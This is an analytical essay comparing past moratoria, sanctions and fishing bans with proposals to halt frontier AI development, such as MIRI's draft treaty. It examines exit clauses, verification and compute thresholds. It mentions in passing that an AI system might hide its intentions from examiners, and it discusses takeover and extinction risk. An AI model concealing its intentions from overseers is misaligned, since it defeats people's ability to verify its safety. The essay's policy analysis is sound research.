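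Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift the pause and on what terms. They had little data on how dangerous the experiments were, but concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

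The guidelines matched precautions to risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory, but riskier ones required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into rules for the researchers it funded. It began to relax the rules in 1978, as the feared accidents failed to happen.

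The pause lasted seven months, and several things made it easy to lift. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them mostly knew each other. The restriction was narrow, so they had few decisions to make. The meeting was part of the original plan, so nobody had to win a vote to reopen the question. Safety rules replaced the pause, which made its end easier to accept for scientists who were still worried.

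The scientists who decided at Asilomar to end the pause also wanted to do the experiments. Most members of the Whaling Commission, by contrast, have no whaling industry, and the promised review never led them to lift the moratorium. The researchers' control prevented a similar deadlock at Asilomar. They turned out to be right about the risk, but their strong interest in reaching that conclusion makes Asilomar weaker evidence that a pause will end only when it is safe to end it.

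The public argument had barely begun when the pause ended. Legislators later tried to control the research, and some activists and scientists wanted to ban it, according to the magazine Distillations. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and lifted it about seven months later after a panel of residents recommended extra safeguards. If the original pause had been a law, politicians would have had to repeal it during this controversy, and it might have lasted much longer.

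### Vicuña wool and elephant ivory

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) of 1973 has a routine procedure for lifting a ban. Its members list the most threatened species in Appendix I, which rules out international commercial trade. Species in Appendix II can be traded if the exporting country finds that the trade will not threaten their survival and issues a permit. The members meet every two or three years, and two-thirds of those voting can move a species between the lists. They can also limit a move to one country's animals, or allow trade in only one product.

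The vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama, has some of the finest wool in the world. By the 1960s hunters had reduced the population in the Andes to perhaps 10,000. The species went into Appendix I when the convention entered into force in 1975. In 1987 the members moved some herds in Peru and Chile to Appendix II, but only for trade in cloth made from wool sheared from live animals. Later conferences added more herds and products. There are now several hundred thousand vicuñas, and the trade has lasted for almost forty years, although poachers still kill some.

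Live shearing made the trade relatively safe to reopen. A village that earns money from shearing vicuñas every year or two has a reason to protect them from poachers. Starting with a few herds also limited the damage that could result if the members had misjudged the risk.

Relaxing the ivory ban went less smoothly. In 1989, after poachers had killed about half of Africa's elephants in a decade, the members moved the African elephant to Appendix I. In 1997 they moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II, and those three countries sold about 50 tonnes of stockpiled ivory to Japan in 1999. The members moved South Africa's elephants to Appendix II in 2000, and all four countries together sold about 100 tonnes to Japan and China in 2008. As part of the deal for the second sale, the four agreed not to propose any more sales for nine years.

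They have held no such sale since. Poaching rose sharply after 2008, and researchers disagree about whether the sale encouraged it or whether growing Chinese demand would have increased poaching anyway. These elephants are still in Appendix II, but the conditions of their listing allow almost no international trade in their ivory.

Buyers cannot easily tell a legal tusk from a poached one. If a sale in Botswana revives demand, poachers may kill elephants in Kenya, so the countries that want the ban lifted don't bear all the risk. The members could relax the vicuña ban for one country without much danger to the others, but even a partial relaxation of the ivory ban may have weakened it everywhere.

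### The reverse veto

The United Nations Security Council can order all UN members to stop trading with a country or selling it weapons. Unlike treaties, these sanctions are imposed on a target that never agrees to them. The Council has tried several ways of ending them, while its voting rules have hardly changed.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If a resolution imposes sanctions without an end date, the Council normally has to pass another to end them, and a single permanent member can veto that one too, even if the other fourteen members want the sanctions lifted. The lawyer David Caron named this the "reverse veto" in 1993.

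The UN Security Council imposed a nearly total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following February, but the embargo continued with new conditions. According to MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995), Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction, accept Kuwait's borders, return Kuwaiti property and missing people, and comply with "all other relevant resolutions". Some Council members took this last condition to include a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own population. That resolution had no precise criteria for compliance, so a government that wanted to keep the sanctions could always point to something Iraq had not done.

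Galbraith (2015) writes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that the American reverse veto prevented the Council from reducing the sanctions on Iraq. The Council let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, but the embargo remained. In 1997, while Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors, the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. This gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. The Council lifted the embargo in May 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew Saddam Hussein.

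### Sanctions with an end date

The sanctions on Iraq made other governments wary of open-ended sanctions. *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) describes the end of unlimited sanctions in the Security Council's recent practice. In May 2000, for example, the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. The two countries made peace that December, and the embargo lapsed in May 2001 without another resolution. The Council also set a one-year limit on sanctions against Liberia in 2001, but it renewed them.

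When UN sanctions have a time limit, a permanent member of the Security Council can end them by vetoing their renewal, as happened with the sanctions on Mali in 2023. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) explains that Russia vetoed a draft that would have renewed both the sanctions and the panel of experts that monitored them. Russia then proposed renewing the sanctions without the panel, but too few members voted for this. The sanctions therefore expired, even though both drafts would have renewed them and the dispute was about monitoring.

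The Council has also let the secretary-general determine when a condition has been met. In November 1995 it arranged for its arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia to end in stages once the secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had all signed the Dayton peace agreement. They signed in December, and the embargo ended the following June, four days after the parties to the conflict agreed on limits for their heavy weapons. Because the Council had voted in advance, no member could later delay the end of the embargo by demanding something new.

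Even a clear condition for lifting a restriction can become impossible to meet. In 1999 the Council decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, would end once the secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. They never handed him over, and Galbraith notes that his death made the condition impossible to meet. The Council had by then changed the sanctions several times, but a restriction with no other way to end could have lasted forever.

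### How UN sanctions on Iran returned

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so they negotiated an unusual procedure, which the Council adopted in Resolution 2231.

The sanctions ended in January 2016, when the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had taken the required steps. After that, any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another was seriously failing to comply. The old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. The negotiators had made the reverse veto a way to enforce the deal, since any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

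Galbraith calls such a clause a trigger termination, because someone other than the Council can trigger the end of a measure. Its effect depends on who can use it, what they have to find, and how quickly it takes effect. In Resolution 2231, one government's belief was enough to trigger the clause. Galbraith thought this was barely lawful and advised the Council to set a higher threshold in most other cases. She also expected governments to use such powers rarely, partly because doing so could hurt them politically.

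The United States first tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, but it had left the deal two years earlier. Most Council members held that it was no longer a participant, and its notice had no effect. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but reached no agreement with Iran. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won only four votes a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

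The three governments had held the power to restore the sanctions for almost ten years. They probably used it when they did because it would have expired with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

Russia, China and Iran rejected the European notice as invalid. The procedure had overcome the threat of a veto, but it could not make Russia and China enforce sanctions they opposed. A rule about defaults can settle a restriction's formal status and still leave open whether the most important states will observe it.

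### A fishing ban that depends on a number

The Donut Hole is an area of high seas in the Bering Sea, between the American and Russian fishing zones, that covers about 55,000 square nautical miles. Fleets from several countries fished it heavily for pollock in the late 1980s, catching more than a million tonnes in 1989 alone. By 1992 the fish had almost disappeared. Dunlap recounts that the United States, Russia, Japan, China, South Korea and Poland agreed to stop fishing and, after ten conferences, reached a treaty in 1994.

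Under the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994), the parties set a catch limit each year by consensus. If they cannot agree, the limit depends on the total weight of pollock in the Aleutian Basin, the deep part of the Bering Sea, which one American and one Russian institution jointly estimate. If the institutions lack the data, the parties use an American estimate for a smaller area around Bogoslof Island and treat it as 60% of the total. The limit is zero if the total is below 1.67 million tonnes. Otherwise, a table in the treaty sets a higher limit. In practice, a survey around Bogoslof would have to find about one million tonnes for the limit to rise above zero.

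This condition is much more precise than the one in the whaling moratorium. A country cannot keep the fishery closed just by refusing to agree to the total catch. It might still obstruct the next step, because the parties must also agree on national quotas or, failing that, on a common system for managing the fishery. The treaty has no formula for breaking a deadlock over that system.

Nobody has had to test that gap, because the fish have not recovered. In 2007 the estimate was 487,000 tonnes, 29% of the threshold, according to the Alaska Fisheries Science Center's *Annual Conference on Convention on Pollock Resources*. Japan complained that more than ten years of moratorium had brought no sign of recovery, according to minutes published by NOAA, the US ocean agency. At the conference that began in November 2023, Japan again regretted that the fishery had never reopened, and the parties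 set the catch limit for 2024 at zero (Annual Conference of the Parties, 2024).

The moratorium has lasted for more than thirty years because its condition remains unmet, so it has not outlived its reason. In 2023 the United States suspended the Bogoslof survey, which counts the fish, because of limited funds and other priorities. It was considering a survey only every four years, arguing that the stock was unlikely to change much in the meantime. Japan objected because without a survey nobody can show that the threshold has been reached. The country that pays for the evidence therefore has some control over when the restriction can end, even if it acts in good faith.

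### An Arctic agreement that one party can end

For most of history, ice made fishing in the central Arctic Ocean impossible. As the ice retreated, the European Union and nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed to keep commercial fishing boats out of the high seas there until they had rules for managing the catch. The agreement entered into force on 25 June 2021.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's text of the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* sets an initial term of sixteen years, until June 2037. The agreement then renews automatically for five years at a time unless a party objects, either at the last meeting before the term ends or in writing at least six months before it ends. Any one of the ten parties can therefore end the restriction for all of them.

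A party can also withdraw at any time on six months' notice, and the others remain bound. A government that only wanted to fish would often do better to withdraw than to block an extension, because its competitors would still have to stay out. The right to block an extension is more useful for bargaining, since a government unhappy with the progress of talks can threaten to end the agreement unless the others accept a new one.

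The parties can open the fishery before 2037 if they agree by consensus that the fish stocks could support it and set up a body to manage the catch. They have no threshold like the one for Bering Sea pollock, because nobody yet knows what fish are there. They have set up a joint research programme to find out.

The parties missed their June 2024 deadline for adopting rules for exploratory fishing, which would test whether a commercial fishery is feasible. The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025) reports that all ten parties attended in June 2025, despite the war in Ukraine, but that the draft rules still contained many disputed passages. The parties planned to continue negotiating in Tokyo in February 2026. If they cannot agree on rules for a few test voyages, they may also struggle to agree on a permanent fisheries body by 2037.

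The agreement has not yet had to restrain anyone. The parties wrote that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable soon. Like the Antarctic mining ban, the agreement is easy to keep while the activity it forbids is unprofitable.

### Who has to act, and on what evidence

| Restriction | Who can end or ease it | If nobody acts | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Scientists at a planned meeting | No formal rule | A judgement about safety |
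| CITES trade bans | Two-thirds of members voting | The ban continues | Partly measurable |
| Sanctions on Iraq | The Council, without a veto | They continue | Partly measurable, with vague additions |
| Sanctions on Mali | The Council, or one permanent member blocking renewal | They expire | No fixed test |
| Yugoslav arms embargo, after November 1995 | The secretary-general, by reporting the signatures | It continues | Three signatures |
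| Bering Sea pollock | All parties, or the formula if they disagree | The formula applies | 1.67 million tonnes of fish |
| Central Arctic fishing | All parties, or any one when an extension is due | It continues | A judgement about fish stocks |

If lock-in is strong, most of the restrictions that parties lifted on purpose should have had a deadline or a planned review. The DNA pause and the embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea fit this description, but the vicuña ban does not, because it had no end date. Members began to relax it after twelve years. They had a regular conference with the power to do so, and could start with a few herds instead of lifting the whole ban.

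A measurable condition for lifting a restriction seems to be of limited help on its own. The whaling countries had a scientific method for setting safe catches, but the Commission had never agreed that a favourable result would end the moratorium. Iraq's weapons programmes were largely gone, but key governments did not believe it, and the United States wanted more than disarmament. The signing of the Dayton agreement worked better as a condition because everyone could see that it had happened and the Security Council had already decided what would follow.

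In the DNA, vicuña and Yugoslav cases, other controls also replaced the restriction. Scientists had laboratory rules, wool traders had permits, and the former Yugoslav armies had limits on their heavy weapons. People who still feared the activity could support lifting the restriction because the activity would still be controlled. The whaling negotiators never agreed on an inspection system to replace the moratorium.

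## Whether the record carries over to a halt on AI

Critics of an AI halt have worried both that governments would never lift it and that it would collapse before it did much good. Both concerns came up in a 2023 debate over pausing AI development, and the history of earlier restrictions offers some support for each. How far that history applies depends on how closely AI development resembles what governments restricted before.

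### The fear that a halt would never end

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, classed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and a 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as moratoria that soon ended. He classed the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, along with the moratoria on human cloning and on editing genes that people pass on to their children, as ones that became indefinite bans. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would legally hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end date.

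Such a restriction could start as a temporary one. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it became part of a plan to close all the country's reactors. Barnett expected governments to extend an AI halt in the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. The system might hide its intentions even from people examining it closely. If governments demanded proof, he doubted developers could supply it within decades. Computing power would also keep improving during a long halt, so AI might leap ahead when the halt ended, and fear of that leap would be a reason to extend the halt again.

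Barnett also worried that more people would be able to break the rules as AI became cheaper to train. He thought a halt could last more than a few decades only under something like a global police state. The effects on institutions and culture might outlast the halt. He pointed out that eastern Germans still vote differently from western Germans, decades after reunification.

One of his examples, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, does not fit his division. It collapsed in 1961 and belongs in a third group that he leaves out, moratoria that broke down. The treaty that followed in 1963 let testing continue underground. The bans on cloning and gene editing fit better, but governments have probably had much less to gain from cloning people than they would from advanced AI.

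Supporters of a pause replied that governments would drop it long before they accepted a world police state. They also argued that a halt could end in stages, with experts approving particular kinds of AI as safe while the rest stayed forbidden, much as governments restrict nuclear explosions but allow power stations. Since nobody knows how much time safety research needs, they thought it reckless not to create a way to halt AI development.

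The first of these replies lends a lot of support to the other fear. If governments would rather abandon a halt than tolerate the surveillance it needed, the halt would collapse once AI became cheap enough to require that surveillance.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI and argued that the present course is more likely than a halt to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. This argument is in tension with MIRI's main claim, that nobody knows how to control such a system, but it answers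 critics who think somebody will learn how.

### The fear that a halt would not last

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, expected a realistic pause to cover only some countries and only software. She thought the researchers who cared least about safety would then work for laboratories elsewhere, often remotely, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. As other countries caught up, political pressure to end the pause would grow, and governments would probably end it in a hurry.

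Meanwhile, chips would improve. Belrose used a historical rate at which the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, so after ten years the same money would buy 16 times as much. If the pause then ended abruptly, developers could use all the added computing power at once. She considered sudden jumps the most dangerous way for AI to progress, because developers learn how to correct a system by studying one that is only slightly weaker.

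Belrose shared the worry about tyranny. She thought governments would probably never achieve a global halt, and that a halt would do more harm than good. These claims are consistent, but she needed a separate argument for each.

Some later critics worry that local officials in China would shield AI companies that brought growth and prestige, as some shielded polluting factories in the 2010s. A laboratory could also evade a legal limit by training several models, each just below it, and merging them. China's national government has a reason to cooperate while the country depends on foreign technology for advanced chips, but that reason will weaken as its own industry catches up. Japan left the naval treaty, and the United States left the ABM Treaty, after each came to see the limits as holding it back.

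Some people who favour a slower, supervised build-up of AI have run war games of such regimes and report that these often broke down. This is weak evidence, because the results of war games depend heavily on their designers' assumptions.

More recent proposals are designed to fix the weaknesses that Belrose described. Scher and colleagues agree that a partial halt would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft therefore restricts chips and research as well as training, and lets its members act against countries that stay outside.

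Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that monitoring is possible for now because the industry is so large, but that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that monitoring would become impossible. He offered this as a reason to act soon. It is also a reason to doubt that any halt could last for decades, unless the halt also slowed the progress that reduces the resources AI needs.

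### Why one kind of case cannot settle both

To learn whether a halt on AI would become permanent, we need cases where the parties could have lifted a restriction after the reason for it had gone. The whaling moratorium comes closest, at least for abundant species such as the minke. The Bering Sea fishing ban provides no evidence on this question, because the fish have not recovered and the reason for the ban remains.

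To learn whether an AI halt would collapse, we need to look at past restrictions on things that capable states badly wanted to do. The Antarctic mining ban is therefore poor evidence, and the ABM Treaty is much better.

The fears could also come true together, if inspections continued for years in the countries that complied while one government secretly trained a forbidden system. People disagree about when AI would be safe to build, so they would also disagree about whether a halt had lasted too long. After ten years, Barnett might say it should already have been lifted, while MIRI might call it a success.

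### How the proposals would end

The MIRI draft has the most detailed terms. It would ban training any AI model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and monitor training above 10²². Article XV begins: "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration." A state may leave under the usual supreme-interests clause, with twelve months' notice.

The rest of Article XV, which MIRI's *Summary* calls a process for orderly withdrawal, is far stricter than the withdrawal clauses of most arms control treaties. During the notice period, the departing state must cooperate to ensure that it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". It must destroy its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or hand control of them to the remaining powers. After it leaves, other members may still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they have credible evidence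 that it is working towards superintelligence.

A state that withdraws from a treaty under a supreme-interests clause is normally free of the treaty's limits. Under the MIRI draft, however, a government that wanted superintelligence would gain nothing by withdrawing lawfully, and would lose its chips. It would do better to cheat, or to announce its withdrawal and keep the chips. Russia chose to cheat on the INF Treaty rather than leave it, and the MIRI draft would give a state more reason to do the same.

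Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the clause may not hold, citing North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest adding physical barriers. Chinese and American officials could each install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either way, a government would lose the forbidden capability when its partners withdrew consent, whatever it thought of its legal obligations. It would also have to trust its rivals with control over computers that its economy relied on.

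The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Under Article XIV, amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council". Either country could therefore keep the halt in place against the wishes of every other government. Other parties could recommend changes but would have no vote. The council would hold a review conference every three years but would not have to change anything.

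The rules could be eased somewhat without an amendment. A technical body could raise the limits, or permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, as long as neither council member vetoed the change. Its director could also make urgent changes alone for thirty days if inaction posed a security risk. This power seems more useful for tightening the rules than for relaxing them.

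The same consensus rule weakens enforcement. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the approval of every council member, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each country spy on the other and by placing inspectors from both countries in the facilities where monitored training takes place.

Articles XIV and XV set no condition for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues discuss possible conditions, including a safety research field with a record of success over several years, a scientific consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI. World leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially decades.

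Their plan for after the halt would keep "safety and coordination mechanisms" in place while the world builds superintelligence. Barnett could fairly cite this as proof that enforcement powers would outlast the halt. But the recombinant DNA pause and the vicuña ban were easier to lift because other controls replaced them. Likewise, governments that still feared AI might agree to end a halt only if much of the monitoring stayed.

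Advocates of a supervised build-up have complained that the MIRI draft has no real exit plan. The draft's defenders answer that future officials should make the decision because they will know more than anyone does now. That is a good reason not to fix an exact test for ending the halt today, but the promise to review the whaling moratorium by 1990 also left the test open.

The ban on research would also prevent researchers from testing their safety methods on more capable systems, making it harder to show that the methods work. The United States similarly lost a source of evidence when it suspended the Bogoslof fish survey. The MIRI draft would allow exceptions for safety testing, and how quickly the halt could end might depend on how broad those exceptions were.

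ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. The first would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. The second would create international institutions so that the controls do not collapse under rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. The paper's summary includes no voting rule or exit terms.

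The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, scientists must broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public must strongly support it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met, which countries' publics would count, or whether a state could leave.

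The second condition could keep the ban in place after the first had been met. Many people might object to superintelligence because they think it would take their jobs or because they find the idea repugnant, and no safety research would change their minds. Their objection would be like that of people who oppose whaling because they think it cruel. Supporters of the statement could answer that the public is entitled to refuse a technology for reasons other than safety. On that view, a long ban would be the intended result.

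Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of a pause with a very different condition for ending. The United States would first ask companies to stop all training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. It would urge other countries to do the same and tell them that it might lift its pause if they refused. This gives other countries a reason to join and keeps the United States from pausing alone for long. But it also allows the pause to end because cooperation failed, when AI may be no safer than before.

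Other proposals avoid a complete stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require oversight of AI development above a computing threshold. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others to spread the development of superintelligence, which they otherwise expected within about a year, over "maybe a decade or so". Under such plans, governments would make many smaller decisions about whether to allow the next step, instead of a single decision to lift a ban, and could get stuck at any step.

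These are all private proposals, and governments would probably rewrite the clauses on withdrawing from a halt and lifting it more than any others. The United States refused to sign the Antarctic mining ban until the other governments added a way to withdraw.

### Comparing AI with what governments restricted before

| Activity | Who can do it | Can outsiders see it? | Gain from resuming | Time needed to resume |
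|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | A few countries with fleets | Yes | Small | Almost none for Japan |
| Antarctic mining | A few rich states | Yes | None so far | Years |
| Nuclear testing | States with nuclear weapons | Yes, except very small tests | Small for the United States and Russia | Months to more than two years |
| National missile defence | A few powers | Yes | Uncertain, but the United States wanted it | Years |
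| Anti-personnel mines | Almost any state | Often not | Large for a state that fears invasion | Short |
| Training the largest AI models | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese | The buildings, but not what the chips are doing | Possibly enormous | Short if the chips remain |

Few actors can currently build the most advanced AI, which looks favourable for a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. In this respect AI is closer to the small field of recombinant DNA research in 1974 than to landmines, which almost any army can obtain. But the scientists at Asilomar had chosen to pause and could decide when to resume, whereas many AI researchers would be stopping because a government made them. The group of capable people would also grow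 if training became cheaper.

Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. A typical AI chip, the H100, uses about 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts and is very hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to locate. Their draft would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring.

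Once inspectors find the building, they still need to establish how its chips are used, because the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would therefore examine the code and data used in monitored training runs. This recreates the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described. The data may include trade secrets, medical records or military work, so a government might refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. Chips that could securely report their own use might reduce the problem, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

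AI differs most from earlier cases in the size of the possible gain. Barnett suggested that a country that developed advanced AI alone might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. Nobody expected comparable wealth from whaling, and even missile defences were expected to provide only protection. The repeated-game model predicts that even fast detection will not prevent cheating when cheating could bring a lasting lead of this kind.

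MIRI argues that no country would gain by building a superintelligence with present methods, because it would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, so the strength of a halt depends unusually heavily on what leaders believe. By contrast, American and Soviet leaders did not have to agree on a scientific theory to know that the other side's missiles were dangerous.

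This belief would also be hardest to sustain near the end of a halt. Suppose safety research goes well and experts grow confident that people could control a superintelligence. The same evidence that would justify lifting the halt would also convince each government that it could win by moving first. A halt might therefore be most likely to break down just as the parties were preparing to lift it, especially if the formal process took years.

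Simulations and other substitutes for testing helped the nuclear test moratorium last. An AI halt would leave existing models available, which would preserve many of AI's benefits and reduce the pressure to resume development. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running those models and build specialised systems for uses such as driving. But existing AI is a poor substitute for more advanced AI if a government wants a decisive military advantage or a cure for ageing.

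Keeping the existing models in use would also keep the data centres open and many of their engineers employed. The loss of skills would therefore do little to prevent a restart, as with Japan's whalers, unless the ban on research drove the leading scientists into other fields.

Breakout time would be short for the same reason. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They did not propose dismantling because it would deprive people of AI that is already safe to use. They rely on inspections and the threat of force to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

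A proposal from September 2026 would instead base a halt's limits on breakout time. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the target would be two to three years, so that governments would still have about one year if the estimate proved much too optimistic. Governments could allow more capable models if they allowed fewer chips, or the reverse.

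The difficulty is that the proposal estimated AI might be only one to two years from doing AI research without human help. To reach the target, governments would have to delete some of the best existing models. They could not delete the models that anyone can download, which the proposal estimated were only six to eight months behind the best. Limits on uranium are also easier to plan, because having half the material for a bomb does not help a country make the other half, whereas an AI model can help its owner build the next one.

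### What three years of better algorithms would do

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $6 million to train this year would cost $1 million next year, even if the price of computing stayed the same. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold.

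If governments stop all large training runs for three years but let research on algorithms continue at full pace, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, or by a factor of 216 in total. If they also slow the research to a tenth of its usual pace, measured in logarithms, the computing needed falls by a factor of 6 to the power 0.3, or about 1.7, over the three years. The table applies this calculation to the limits in the MIRI draft.

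| Pace of research over three years | Fall in computing needed | What a run of 10²⁴ operations would match at the start of the halt | Time for 16 chips to match a run of 10²⁴ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 216 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 days |
| Half | 15 times | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 7 weeks |
| One tenth | 1.7 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 14 months |

At the start of the halt, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring would need two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, which is much of the reason for exempting it. After three years of research at full pace, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in under four days. To restore the two-year delay, governments would have to monitor anything more powerful than about a fourteenth of one chip, which would include many ordinary computers. If research had instead run at a tenth of that pace for the three years, they would only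 have to lower the exemption from 16 chips to about nine.

A fixed limit would also fail for large training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a halt began now and research continued at full pace, then after about two years and seven months a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁶ does today. Companies could then lawfully train models as capable as those that prompted the halt.

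The MIRI limit is already less restrictive than when it was proposed. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ in 2025 partly because it was below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for its R1 model. After one year at the sixfold rate, a run at the limit would match a 2025 run of 6 × 10²⁴, which is more than R1 used. Scher and colleagues expected this, and their proposal would let the technical body lower the limit.

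Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent progress, which suggests that a limit on computing alone would not stay effective for long. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work, so a ban on large training runs would slow their progress somewhat even if the research itself stayed legal. Existing AI models could speed up the research, though. The pace is very hard to predict, and a single invention could upset any forecast. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

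The pace of research also determines how far AI would jump when the halt ended. Suppose the largest training run before the halt used 10²⁶ operations. After three years of full-pace research, a developer with the same chips could immediately train a model that would have needed 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations before the halt. If research had slowed to a tenth of that pace, the figure would be 1.7 × 10²⁶. Better chips would multiply both figures by about 2.3 for the same money, at the rate Belrose used.

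A 216-fold jump equals at most three years of normal progress in algorithms, but it would come all at once. Developers would have no intermediate models to learn from, which is the danger Belrose described, and governments would have the reason Barnett predicted to keep extending the halt. Restricting research would avoid most of this, but it would require interviews, watch lists and penalties for scientists, which worry Barnett more than any limit on chips.

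### What each design gives up

If a halt ended on a set date unless the parties renewed it, nobody would need to win a vote to lift it. That would largely answer Barnett's objection. But with only the United States and China on the council, either could end the halt by refusing to renew it. Companies that knew the date could also stockpile chips and prepare enormous training runs for the following day, and a government that expected its rival to do so would have a reason to start early.

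An open-ended halt would remove that deadline, but either country could then keep the halt going indefinitely, using the same reverse veto that kept sanctions on Iraq in place. The country that was behind in AI when the halt began might want to prolong it, because a halt would preserve its rival's lead but stop that lead from growing. Or it might want to end the halt as soon as its own chip industry had caught up.

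Governments could also let the limit rise in steps unless the council voted to stop it. At tenfold a year, the limit would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations in two years, and researchers could study each new generation of models before the next one. But the limit would rise even if their findings were unclear. If stopping the increase needed consensus, a country eager to continue could block any delay.

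Voting rules matter less with two members than they would with many. If the council grew to five and kept its consensus rule, any member could block lifting the halt. A majority rule would make lifting it easier, but the other members could then outvote the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that on a question of national survival. An outvoted superpower could also leave. Requiring the consent of both superpowers and a majority of the other members would prevent either superpower from being outvoted, but either could still block lifting the halt.

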